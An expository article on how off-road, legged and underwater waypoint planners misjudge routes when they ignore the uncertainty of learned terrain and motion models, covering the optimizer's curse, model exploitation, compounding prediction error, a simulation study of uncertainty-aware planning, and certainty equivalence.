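# Waypoint planners that ignore the uncertainty of their learned models

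## Learned models, planners and uncertainty estimates

A waypoint planner is a program that chooses the points, called waypoints, through which an autonomous vehicle will drive, fly or swim. A waypoint may specify a speed or a heading as well as a position. To choose between routes, the planner needs predictions, such as whether the wheels will grip on a slope or how far a current will push an underwater vehicle off course. These predictions often come from a learned model, which engineers have fitted to data. Any learned model has some model error, the difference between what it predicts and what happens. A planner that treats all predictions as equally reliable can pick a route because model error makes it look better than it is. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some let the vehicle correct errors on the way, some penalize or rule out uncertain routes, and some have the system learn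 from the errors it measures.

### The chain from model to tracker

The planner runs each candidate through the model. A candidate is either a route on a map or a sequence of steering and throttle commands. The planner turns each prediction into a cost and keeps the candidate with the lowest total cost. It outputs that candidate as a list of waypoints, and a tracker, the controller that sets steering and speed, drives the vehicle along them.

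Off-road vehicles often have a global planner and a local planner. In *Visual Prompt Based Reasoning for Offroad Mapping using Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the global planner searches a grid of 600 by 600 cells that covers the whole site. The local planner works within a window that moves along the global path, and its immediate goal is a waypoint on the path inside that window. Below both planners, separate control loops handle speed and steering. In *TADPO* (2026), the global planner places sparse waypoints using a coarse map that may omit obstacles. *TADPO* therefore trains its tracker to get through ditches and steer around obstacles between waypoints.

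Only the planner compares routes, so only the planner can reject a bad one. The model returns a number for any route it receives, and the tracker follows the route it is given. Alavilli, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation*, describe the usual flow of information as one-way, from planner to controller, and point out that the vehicle can fail repeatedly when the planner keeps proposing paths that the controller cannot execute. Their own design also sends information back to the planner, by adding the controller's estimate of its expected performance to the planner's cost function. Manoharan, Mundane and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain*, kept the one-way arrangement. Their planner computed a single path from the first scan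 of the ground and did not replan, and the tracker corrected departures from that path but did not reassess the path itself.

A planner can heavily penalize a hazardous route or forbid it outright. *TravSUITE* (2026) multiplies any breach of a local speed limit by a nearly infinite weight, so that no saving elsewhere can offset it. In *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (Bricarello, Soares and colleagues, 2026), the software for a four-legged robot leaves map cells that the camera has not seen marked as unknown, and it can mark the worst-scoring cells as lethal, meaning that no route may cross them. Both methods work only if the hazard appears in the planner's inputs. In a field trial reported in *ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr and colleagues, 2026), the operators had placed a small wheeled robot too close to a mound of loose soil. The planner rated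 driving up the mound as the best option because its map recorded the shape of the ground but not its friction. The human supervisor stopped the run.

### What the models predict

A learned forward model can predict the vehicle's own motion. It takes the present state (position, heading, speed) and an action, and returns the next state; applying it repeatedly gives a predicted path. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes a truck for fast off-road driving, uses either a general model that engineers have specialised to the truck beforehand or one that adapts to incoming data during the drive. Both must run within the planner's time limit while sharing a graphics processor with localisation and perception. Alavilli and colleagues instead use a formula, the kinematic bicycle model, which computes the path from steering geometry and leaves out slip.

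Terrain is the second. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on satellite images, aerial laser scans and map data to score how easily a vehicle can cross each cell of a large area, from 0 to 1. Zuo and colleagues fit a surface to laser measurements around the robot and compute slope, roughness and step height from it. Bricarello and colleagues use a camera image to predict the effects of stepping on each patch of ground, including how far the foot will slide and how much energy the step will take.

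Path planning for underwater vehicles requires a model of the currents. *3D Underwater Path Planning via Generative Flow Field Surrogates* (2026) uses generative models in place of a flow simulation. Over longer distances, the current data come from an ocean forecast. *Optimal mean-time path planning for unmanned underwater vehicles* (2026) treats such forecasts as uncertain enough that the planner should receive several current models at once. It looks for the path with the shortest travel time averaged over all of them, which can differ from the best path under any single model.

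### How planners score a route

A graph search works on a map divided into cells. Each cell is a node, and each step to a neighbouring cell is an edge with a cost, typically its length multiplied by the difficulty that the learned model assigns to the ground there. A route's cost is the sum of its edge costs. The A* algorithm finds the lowest-cost route without trying them all. For each cell $n$ it reaches, it adds $g(n)$, the lowest cost found so far from the start, to $h(n)$, an estimate of the remaining cost that must never exceed the true one. It then extends the search from the cell with the smallest sum. D* Lite, the global planner in *Visual Prompt Based Reasoning*, reuses earlier results when the map changes. Hybrid A*, the local planner there, attaches a heading to each node and joins nodes by arcs that the vehicle can steer. If the model assigns a difficulty of 1 to firm ground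 and 3 to rough ground, a 30-metre shortcut over rough ground costs 90 and an 80-metre detour on firm ground costs 80, so the search takes the detour. This choice does not depend on how much driving data, if any, supports the figure of 3.

Sampling planners do without a graph. Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI) starts from a current guess at the next stretch of steering and throttle commands, adds random noise to produce hundreds of variants, and runs each variant through the motion model. Each run, or rollout, gets a total cost $S_k$, often made up of distance to the goal and the terrain cost at every predicted position. The new command at each time step $t$ is a weighted average of the $K$ sampled commands:

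$$u_t \leftarrow \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,u_t^{(k)}, \qquad w_k=\frac{\exp(-S_k/\lambda)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-S_j/\lambda)}$$

Lowering $\lambda$ shifts weight towards the best-scoring rollouts, until they have nearly all of it. The vehicle executes the first command, and the planner then plans a short way ahead again from the new position, a cycle called model predictive control (MPC). In simulation, Zuo and colleagues draw 512 rollouts of 80 steps ten times a second, or more than 400,000 predicted positions every second. A planner of this kind can only find routes near the ones it has drawn. *AlphaTruck* replaces plain random noise with a sampler that spreads the rollouts evenly through the free space on the local map.

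The cross-entropy method also draws random candidates, but it narrows the search in rounds. Manoharan and colleagues describe each candidate path by 22 numbers, the coefficients of two polynomials, and begin with a bell-shaped distribution over those numbers centred on the straight line to the goal. The planner draws 100 paths, scores them, refits the distribution to the best-scoring 25 and draws again. After five rounds it returns the best-scoring path. The planner predicts the vehicle's height, tilt and four wheel contacts at each of the 100 points on every path, so one plan takes about 50,000 predictions.

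### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. For example, when a vehicle approaches a ridge, the ground beyond the ridge is out of sight and may level out or drop away. As Manoharan and colleagues put it, many surfaces fit the measured points equally well while having quite different heights and slopes in the blind spot. One scan from the crest would remove most of this uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the world that more data would not remove. On loose gravel, the wheels slip a little more on one pass than on the next, even with the same speed and steering. A hundred passes would give good estimates of the average slip and its spread, but the next slip would still be unpredictable.

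Many methods report epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as variances that add up to a total. Yanes Luis, Casado Pérez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Reconstruction in Actuatic Disaster Scenarios with Autonomous Vehicles* that only the epistemic part is useful to a survey vessel deciding where to measure, since further sampling does not change the aleatoric part. A vehicle that has to reach a destination cannot dismiss the aleatoric part so easily, because a wheel can slide on gravel and off a ledge however well the model describes the spread of outcomes.

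The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. Slip that seems random given only speed and steering may become partly predictable once a camera shows which stones are wet. Some errors belong to neither kind. In Zuo and colleagues' trial, dense laser measurements could have left very little uncertainty about the mound's shape, but the planner would still have had no information about the loose soil.

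### How to compute an estimate

Five methods for quantifying epistemic uncertainty recur in this literature. Each rests on assumptions, and experiments are needed to check whether the estimates match the real errors.

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, usually neural networks that differ in their random starting values. Where they disagree, the data have not settled the answer. With $M$ models $\hat f_1,\dots,\hat f_M$, the mean prediction and the sample covariance at an input $x$ are

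$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat f_i(x),\qquad \hat\Sigma(x)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(\hat f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)\bigl(\hat f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^{\mathsf T}$$

The diagonal of $\hat\Sigma$ holds the variance of each predicted quantity, such as forward speed or turning rate, and planners often sum these variances into a single figure. Yanes Luis and colleagues train five networks and divide by $M$ instead of $M-1$, which makes the variance a fifth smaller. Each network also outputs a noise variance, and they use the average of these as the aleatoric part. They also test Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network 30 times with random units switched off and measures the spread of its outputs. This requires training one network instead of five, but in their tests each estimate took about ten times as long as the ensemble's. These methods all assume that the models' errors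 scatter around the truth. If every member makes the same mistake, the covariance at that point is close to zero.

A Gaussian process gets its variance from the positions of the measurements. Its core is a kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that states how strongly the values at two places should resemble each other. Zuo and colleagues use a common kernel for the height of the ground:

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

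Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the height before any measurement and $\ell$ is the distance over which heights stay alike. After measurements at a set of places, the variance at a new place $x_*$ is

$$\sigma_f^2(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\mathsf T}\bigl(K+\sigma_n^2 I\bigr)^{-1}k_*$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between the measured places, $k_*$ those between the measured places and the new one, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the measurement noise. With a single, almost noiseless measurement, the variance is near zero on the spot, about 63 per cent of $\sigma_s^2$ at a distance $\ell$ and 98 per cent at $2\ell$. For given kernel settings the measured heights do not appear in the formula at all, so a jagged boulder field and a lawn with the same pattern of measurements get the same variance. The method assumes one length scale and one noise level for the whole map, which Yanes Luis and colleagues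 criticise for fields that are smooth in some parts and abrupt in others. The cost of the exact calculation also grows with the cube of the number of measurements, and Zuo and colleagues therefore use an approximation that summarises the measurements in a small set of representative points.

Evidential regression needs only one network and one pass. For each quantity the network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a distribution over the mean and the variance of the answer. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the uncertainties are

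$$\sigma_{\text{ale}}^2=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \sigma_{\text{epi}}^2=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The epistemic variance is thus the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$, which acts like a count of imaginary observations behind the prediction. In training, Bricarello and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the error multiplied by $2\nu+\alpha$, so the same error is penalized more when the network predicts more evidence. However, the network fits $\nu$ on its training examples, and the method assumes, without anything in the formulas to enforce it, that $\nu$ will fall on ground unlike any of them.

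The fourth approach leaves the model's output alone and measures how far a new input lies from the training data. In its simplest form,

$$d(x)=\min_i\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and $\phi$ turns a raw input, say a patch of an image, into a list of features. Bricarello and colleagues mention two variants from earlier systems. EVORA, a planner for off-road vehicles, uses the density of training examples around the new input in feature space; STEPP, which learns from people walking, trains a network to reproduce familiar features and takes a poor reproduction as a sign of unfamiliar ground. Such measures assume that model error grows with distance, and that the chosen distance weighs things sensibly. How many metres per second of extra speed count for as much as a change from grass to sand? The designer has to decide, and the result has no physical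 unit that a planner could compare with the width of a track.

The last method applies to a map with a fixed number of adjustable coefficients. Once a program has found the coefficients that fit the measurements best, it can ask how quickly the fit gets worse as they change. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the fitting error, records that curvature. Its inverse serves as a covariance: steep curvature means that the data hold a coefficient firmly in place, gentle curvature that they hardly constrain it. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, presents this as the Laplace approximation. Manoharan and colleagues write the height of the ground as a sum of 200 fixed waves, fit the 200 amplitudes to as many as 35,000 measured points, and compute

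$$\Sigma=\sigma_z^2\bigl(\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Phi+\eta I\bigr)^{-1},\qquad u(p)=\phi(p)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma\,\phi(p)$$

In these formulas, $\phi(p)$ lists the values of the waves at the point $p$, $\Phi$ stacks those lists for all measured points, $\sigma_z$ is the measurement scale and $u(p)$ is the variance of the height at $p$. The small constant $\eta=0.001$ keeps the inverse stable. It also caps the uncertainty, so a combination of waves that no measurement constrains gets a standard deviation of about 32 times $\sigma_z$. The estimate assumes that the chosen waves can represent the real ground and that all measurements are equally noisy. Manoharan and colleagues call it a local stand-in for uncertainty from missing observations and do not present it as a calibrated probability.

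### Why errors are uneven across a map

Training data are concentrated where vehicles have already driven. Viswanath and colleagues assembled 1,130 kilometres of driven GPS tracks from sites covering about 1,244 square kilometres, which they believe to be the widest geographic coverage of any off-road navigation dataset. Yet a strip three metres wide along every track would cover at most 3.4 square kilometres, less than 0.3 per cent of the area. The tracks are also not a random sample of the area. About two thirds of their length lies more than five metres from the centreline of any mapped road or trail, but people chose where to drive and presumably avoided bogs and drop-offs. A track is evidence that the ground was passable, but ground without one could be a swamp or a meadow that nobody had reason to cross. Viswanath and colleagues therefore treat unvisited ground as unknown rather than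 impassable. For that ground, their training weakly pulls the map towards values computed from slope, sudden changes in height and laser reflectivity.

Maps that a vehicle builds as it moves have the same unevenness on a smaller scale. Manoharan and colleagues limited their laser scanner to 10 metres and their depth camera to 5, and any rock or ridge within that range leaves an area behind it with few or no measurements. Coverage can be even sparser on water. In the oil spills simulated by Yanes Luis and colleagues, a vessel with a contact sensor reads at most 200 of the map's 10,000 cells.

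A region of high model error can also be a range of speeds or actions. Alavilli and colleagues give the example of a steep slope that a vehicle can descend safely at low speed but may topple on at high speed. If all the training drives were slow, the model has plenty of data about the slope but none about descending it fast. Bricarello and colleagues found a similar imbalance in footstep data, where ordinary contacts far outnumber bad slips. They sample their robot's memory of 1,000 contacts across the whole range of slip so that it keeps the rare ones. High-error regions tend to lie off the driven tracks and beyond the usual speeds, and many of the candidates a planner considers when searching for a shorter or faster route fall there.

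## How trusting the model leads a vehicle into badly predicted regions

Even an unbiased learned model can mislead a planner. If the model's errors in predicting route cost average out to zero in some high-error region, the planner is still more likely to choose a route whose cost the model underestimates, because it picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. Position errors then grow along the chosen route, and the tracker receives waypoints with no record of how uncertain the predictions were.

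### The lowest of many noisy estimates

In a simple example, a vehicle has one well-known route to its goal, and its model correctly predicts the route's cost of 10. The other routes cross ground for which the model has little data. Each has a true cost of 12, so the vehicle should never take one. The model's cost estimates for these routes are independent and normally distributed around 12, with a standard deviation of 2. Each estimate has a 15.9 per cent chance of falling below 10, which is one standard deviation below the true cost. With $n$ uncertain routes, the chance that at least one has a lower estimated cost than the known route is $1-0.841^n$.

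| Uncertain routes | Chance that the planner picks one | Average of the lowest uncertain estimate | Average true cost of the chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 58% | 9.7 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 82% | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 97% | 8.3 | 11.9 |

If the predictions were exact, considering more candidate routes could only help. Here the model is the same in every row, but as the search widens, the actual drive gets worse while the predicted score of the best uncertain route keeps improving.

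The size of the errors matters as well as the number of routes. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, an estimate would have to err by two standard deviations to fall below 10, and the planner would pick one of twenty such routes 37 per cent of the time instead of 97. When true costs are similar, the noisiest estimates are therefore the most likely to be the lowest, so the planner favours ground where the model has the least data. A penalty for uncertainty would offset some of this bias.

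Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the recommended option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which carries over to costs with the signs reversed. Write $c_i$ for the true cost of route $i$ and $\hat c_i$ for its estimate. Let $s$ be the route with the lowest estimate and $b$ the route with the lowest true cost. Then

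$$\hat c_s-c_s\;\le\;\hat c_b-c_s\;\le\;\hat c_b-c_b$$

The first inequality holds because $s$ has the lowest estimated cost, and the second because $b$ has the lowest true cost. The right-hand side averages zero because $b$ is a fixed route and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side, which is the error on the chosen route, therefore averages zero or less. The errors don't need to be normally distributed or independent for this proof to hold.

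For equally good options with independent, bell-shaped errors, the average disappointment is 0.56 of a standard deviation with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten, according to figures that Ben-Haim reprints from the 2006 paper. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equal gaps between their true values, but an error in the simulation made the disappointment appear to shrink faster than it does. Their 2007 correction gives an average disappointment of 0.54 at a gap of one standard deviation, where the original paper had 0.22, and 0.07 at a gap of three.

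Errors that all the options share do not add to the overestimation caused by choosing the option with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one option looks better than it is. If the errors always coincide, the chance is 50 per cent, and the estimate for the chosen option is right on average.

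Planners such as MPPI score hundreds of rollouts that start from one position and cover much of the same ground. If the model underestimates slip by the same amount everywhere, all the rollouts look better than they are, but their ranking may hardly change. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when one route stays on familiar ground and another enters a region where the model has a separate error. The cross-entropy method can then amplify the mistake. If many of the top-ranked paths in one round score well because they cross a patch where the model underestimates slip, the method will sample more paths through that patch in the next round.

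Smith and Winkler propose treating the estimates sceptically by combining each with a prior estimate of what such an option is usually worth. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions another article, published a year after theirs, that also uses this kind of Bayesian analysis. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. This is a practical problem for a vehicle, because its prior for unvisited ground must come from some source other than visits.

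### Model exploitation

Model error does harm when it reverses the order of two routes, as in the worked example, where the planner chooses a route that costs 12 over one that costs 10. An overoptimistic estimate does no harm by itself. If twenty routes are equally good and their cost estimates are equally noisy, the chosen route will cost more than predicted, but no other choice would have done better on average.

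Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs to choose actions that earn a high total reward, call this model exploitation. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, trace this use of "exploit" back to a 1996 paper by Jeff Schneider on control learning. They date the set phrase to work by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019. Their own definition concerns policies, rules that state which action to take in each situation. With $J(\pi)$ for the average total reward of policy $\pi$, a model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

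$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi')>J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

For a waypoint planner, $\pi$ and $\pi'$ can each stand for a route and how the vehicle drives it, and the reward can be the negative of the cost.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that such pairs are almost impossible to rule out. If the available policies include all small variations on some policy, a reversed pair exists unless the model's ranking of the policies matches their true ranking exactly, or one of the two rankings places all the policies equal. The theorem still applies if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies, so discarding obviously bad candidates does not remove the problem. A short, fixed list of candidates may contain no reversed pair, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no simple condition that guarantees this.

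The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will encounter it or that the loss will be large. It also covers only finite sets of states and actions, whereas a vehicle's position and speed vary continuously. Bhamidipaty and colleagues themselves think that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) measured how much selection matters in practice, using a simulated task in which a program pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. A small neural network learned from 206 demonstrations to imitate the demonstrator and to predict the results of actions. The planner used MPC, with 256 candidate sequences of 12 actions at each step. Because the task was simulated, Pandya could replay the chosen sequences and compare the predictions with what happened.

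Some of the models were trained only on the demonstrations, and others were also trained on "branches", short simulated runs in which random noise altered the demonstrator's actions. On the demonstrators' own actions in held-out recordings, both kinds had almost the same error. On random actions, the demonstration-only models mispredicted the block's position by 14.8 pixels after ten steps, and the others by 7.1. Testing only on recorded actions would have missed this difference, and Pandya recommends testing on actions that the planner might choose.

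With the demonstration-only models, the better of two search methods covered an average of 43.8 per cent of the target, whereas planning with the branch-trained models covered 78.4 per cent. The demonstration-only networks covered 72.1 per cent when they imitated the demonstrator without planning, although they took in new observations less often in that mode. Even the branch-trained models predicted an average of 10.9 pixels of progress for the chosen plans, which achieved only 1.2. That gap may include a general bias in the model as well as the effect of selection.

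Pandya then kept the learned proposals but scored them with the simulator's exact costs. Coverage rose by 12.2 percentage points, with gains in all 15 training runs. Giving the proposal stage exact states while keeping the learned scores produced no detectable gain. The learned scores were therefore a bottleneck in this task, but the task involved a block on a table, and the result may not carry over to a vehicle on a hillside.

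### Errors that grow along the route

Each prediction in a rollout starts from the previous one, so errors carry forward. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted and the true position after $k$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct starting point, and let $L$ be the growth factor, the most by which a single step can multiply an existing gap. Each step enlarges the old gap by at most $L$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$:

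$$e_{k+1}\le L\,e_k+\varepsilon,\qquad e_0=0$$

Adding up the contributions of $H$ steps gives

$$e_H\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 1 cm, $L$ = 1.1 and $H$ = 20, the error can reach about 57 cm. If gaps did not grow ($L=1$), the limit would be 20 cm, one centimetre per step. Doubling the number of steps to 40 with $L$ = 1.1 raises the limit to 4.4 metres. A growth factor above 1 arises easily on a vehicle. If the predicted heading is slightly wrong, the predicted path moves farther from the true one with every metre.

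These figures are upper limits, and in practice some errors cancel. They also assume that $\varepsilon$ is the same at every step. If the one-step error is 1 cm for the first ten steps and 5 cm for the next ten, because the route has entered a high-error region, the limit rises from 57 cm to about 1.2 metres. With an error that large, the model can place the wheels on a track when they will actually be on the slope beside it. The planner then looks up terrain costs at positions the vehicle will not occupy. The later parts of a long rollout therefore tend to have the noisiest costs, which strengthens the selection effect.

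Bhamidipaty and colleagues turn the relation between accuracy and distance into a limit on how far ahead to plan. In their setting each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, so that the planner in effect looks $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A designer chooses a tolerance $\tau$ and accepts reversals in which the model or reality favours its own choice by no more than $\tau$. No reversal beyond that tolerance can occur if the planner looks no further ahead than

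$$H_{\text{safe}}=\frac{(1+\tau)+\sqrt{(1-\tau)^2+4\tau/\delta}}{2}$$

If the tolerance is 1, the most that a single step can earn, and $\delta$ = 0.01, the limit is 11 steps. Cutting $\delta$ to 0.0025 extends the limit to 21 steps, so making the model four times as accurate not quite doubles the horizon. Because $\delta$ is a worst case, one badly modelled patch shortens the guaranteed horizon for the entire map, even where the model predicts well. Designers would also have to know $\delta$, and they usually have too little data in high-error regions to measure it.

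### What the tracker receives

The planner outputs a list of waypoints without most of the information behind its choice. A list that crosses unvisited ground has the same form as one that follows a well-used track. Neither includes the number of measurements that supported the predictions or how narrowly the chosen route beat the next best one.

Suppose the planner predicted a tilt of 5 degrees at some point on the path, but the vehicle tilts 20 degrees when it gets there. If the vehicle is exactly on the path, the tracker has nothing to correct. Steering feedback can keep position errors from growing as in the formula above, but it doesn't correct errors in the predicted slope or grip of the ground under the path. A more accurate tracker will bring the vehicle more reliably to a badly chosen waypoint.

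Wide spacing between waypoints adds to the difficulty. A planner may have scored one curve between two points 20 metres apart, but the tracker receives only the end points and may cross different ground. A tracker with its own sensors and a penalty for steep slopes can avoid some hazards, but it still has to head for the next waypoint. Replanning can move that waypoint once the sensors have a better view, provided the vehicle can still stop or turn round.

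### A test on hidden ground

Manoharan and colleagues tested what happens when a planner ignores uncertainty about ground that its sensors cannot see. Their program fits its ground model, the sum of waves described earlier, to the current scan rather than training it beforehand. A network trained on 2,866 patches of terrain supplies a first guess at the wave amplitudes, and one or two refinement steps then adjust them to the measured points. On patches held out from training, one refinement step brought the average fitting error to 1.93 millimetres, the same as the full solver. This error measures the fit only where there are measurements, and a ridge can still hide a crater from the scan.

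The experiment therefore applies directly to measurements that are missing during planning, but only by analogy to gaps in a training set. In both cases, the planner compares routes using a model that has to fill in missing data.

For every position and heading on a candidate path, the program places a rigid four-wheeled chassis on the fitted surface. It solves for 15 unknowns: the height, pitch and roll of the body and the three coordinates of each wheel's contact point. Twelve equations tie the contact points to the geometry of the chassis, and four require them to lie on the ground. With 16 equations for 15 unknowns there may be no exact solution, so the program finds the one with the smallest squared mismatch. It then computes $J$, a matrix that records how much each of the 15 results would change if the wave amplitudes changed slightly. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the amplitudes,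 the uncertainty of the pose and contacts is approximately

$$\Sigma_{\text{pose}}\approx J\,\Sigma\,J^{\mathsf T}$$

A small blind spot under one wheel can make the predicted roll very uncertain, while a large one several metres to the side has little effect. Two paths through the same part of the map can therefore have different uncertainties, depending on where the wheels go.

The cost of a path includes the squares of the predicted pitch and roll. For an uncertain angle $\theta$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of the square is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$. A planner that scores only the most likely surface leaves out $\sigma^2$. For example, a path over visible ground might have a predicted tilt of 5 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, while a path through a blind spot has a predicted tilt of 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 10. Without the variance, the costs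 are 25 and 9, so the planner chooses the blind spot. With the variance, the costs are 26 and 109, so it chooses the visible ground. Manoharan and colleagues add a similar term for the slope of the ground under each wheel. They give both terms a weight of 1, so the total approximates the average cost, with no extra penalty for risk.

The main test used six synthetic terrains in a simulator, with 30 random pairs of start and goal on each. The goals lay 6 to 8 metres away. Four planners faced the same 180 cases with the same partial scans:

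- the complete planner;
- the same planner with the uncertainty term set to zero;
- Bi-level-opt, an earlier method that shares the chassis model and treats the fitted ground as certain;
- GP-navigation, which maps the ground with a Gaussian process and bars any cell whose variance exceeds a threshold.

A run counted as a failure if the vehicle did not reach the goal within two minutes, became stuck (moved less than 20 centimetres in 20 seconds), or pitched or rolled beyond 40 degrees. The table gives the number of failures on each terrain.

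| Terrain | Complete planner | Uncertainty term off | Bi-level-opt | GP-navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 17 | 12 |
| 4 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 19 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| All 180 runs | 34 (18.9%) | 62 (34.4%) | 83 (46.1%) | 75 (41.7%) |

The planners in the first two columns differ only in the uncertainty term, so those are the columns to compare. Both planners succeeded in 108 cases and both failed in 24. Of the other 48 cases, the complete planner alone succeeded in 38 and the planner without the term alone succeeded in 10. If the term made no difference and the cases were independent, the probability of a split this uneven would be less than 1 in 10,000. The complete planner failed 28 fewer times in total, but the size of the gain varied a good deal, and Terrain 2 alone accounts for 11 of the 28.

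The other two columns are less informative about the effect of uncertainty. GP-navigation takes uncertainty into account but still failed more often than the planner with its uncertainty term switched off. Bi-level-opt ignores uncertainty, as that planner does, but failed in 21 more cases. Differences in how the methods search and what they penalize must explain part of these gaps.

In one run, a bump hid part of the direct route to the goal. The planner without the uncertainty term sent the vehicle straight through the hidden area, where it got stuck. The complete planner routed it around the area, and it reached the goal. In another run, the planner without the term sent the vehicle through poorly observed ground beside a crater, and the vehicle fell in. The complete planner took a wider route.

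The earlier methods failed in similar ways. Bi-level-opt planned a path across a hidden area as if the ground there were smooth, and the vehicle got stuck on bumps. In a scene with two hidden craters, GP-navigation's vehicle fell into one and Bi-level-opt's into the other. In a different scene, GP-navigation's vehicle crossed an uncertain area and narrowly missed the crater next to it, so entering badly predicted ground does not always end in failure.

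These scenes place craters close to the bumps that hide them. The benefit of avoiding hidden ground depends on how often that ground is dangerous, and many blind spots on a natural hillside may be harmless. The simulations also allowed no replanning, so a planner that ignored uncertainty could not change its route when a crater came into view.

Manoharan and colleagues also drove two wheeled robots, a Clearpath Husky and a Clearpath Jackal, at six outdoor sites. The Husky kept to well-observed ground and went around the area behind a tree. The direct path for the Jackal was in full view of its camera but crossed a raised patch of grass, so the planner chose a path near the edge of the observed area, where the predicted slopes were gentler. The runs show that the method works on real robots, but Manoharan and colleagues leave measuring its performance in larger, repeated field trials to future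 work.

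## Planning on the best estimate and correcting on the way

The simulated vehicles in Manoharan and colleagues' test had to follow their first plan to the end. Most real vehicles can measure where they are, compare that with the prediction and plan again, so a planner could treat the model's best estimate as true and correct any errors later. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. It also takes less computation. Faroni and Berenson (2024), in *Online Adaptation of Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Inaccurate Models*, point out that planners that carry uncertainty through the search often need many model evaluations, and that they fail when no route works under every outcome they consider.

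### When the best estimate is enough

For one class of problems, ignoring uncertainty in the cost loses nothing. Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, explain why. The system is linear:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+d_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the command, $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices, and $d_t$ is a random disturbance that averages zero and is independent from step to step. The cost is quadratic, so it grows with the square of the deviation from the target and the square of the command. The lowest average cost still to come from a state $x$ then has the form $x^{\mathsf T}Px$ plus a constant. With $\hat x=Ax_t+Bu_t$ for the predicted next state and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the disturbance, the average future cost is, apart from that constant,

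$$E\bigl[(\hat x+d)^{\mathsf T}P(\hat x+d)\bigr]=\hat x^{\mathsf T}P\hat x+2\hat x^{\mathsf T}P\,E[d]+E\bigl[d^{\mathsf T}Pd\bigr]=\hat x^{\mathsf T}P\hat x+\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma)$$

The middle term vanishes because the disturbance averages to zero. The last term does not contain the command, so noise raises the penalty for every command by the same amount and does not change which command is best.

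The result depends on feedback. The best command is a fixed matrix times the measured state, so the controller has to observe the effect of each disturbance before it issues the next command. Limits on the state or the command also restrict the result, because they make the future cost piecewise quadratic, and certainty equivalence may then be optimal only in parts of the state space. Chuang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such parts, and for a building with radiant-slab heating and cooling, those parts cover the whole operating range. Even there, the controller uses the average disturbance only in the cost and must still respect the limits under every possible disturbance. The theorem therefore does not justify a route planner that also uses its best estimate to check for cliffs and rollover limits.

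This argument fails when the size of the error depends on the route. The covariance is then $\Sigma(x_t,u_t)$, and the last term changes with the planner's choice. Suppose a planner that uses the best estimate compares two ten-step routes, one over unvisited ground with a predicted cost of 100 and one over familiar ground with a predicted cost of 110. It takes the first. If noise adds 4 per step everywhere, the average costs are 140 and 150, and the choice is right. If noise adds 4 per step on unvisited ground but only 1 on familiar ground, the averages are 140 and 120, and the choice is wrong. The variance term reversed the ranking in the same way in the earlier example of the tilting vehicle.

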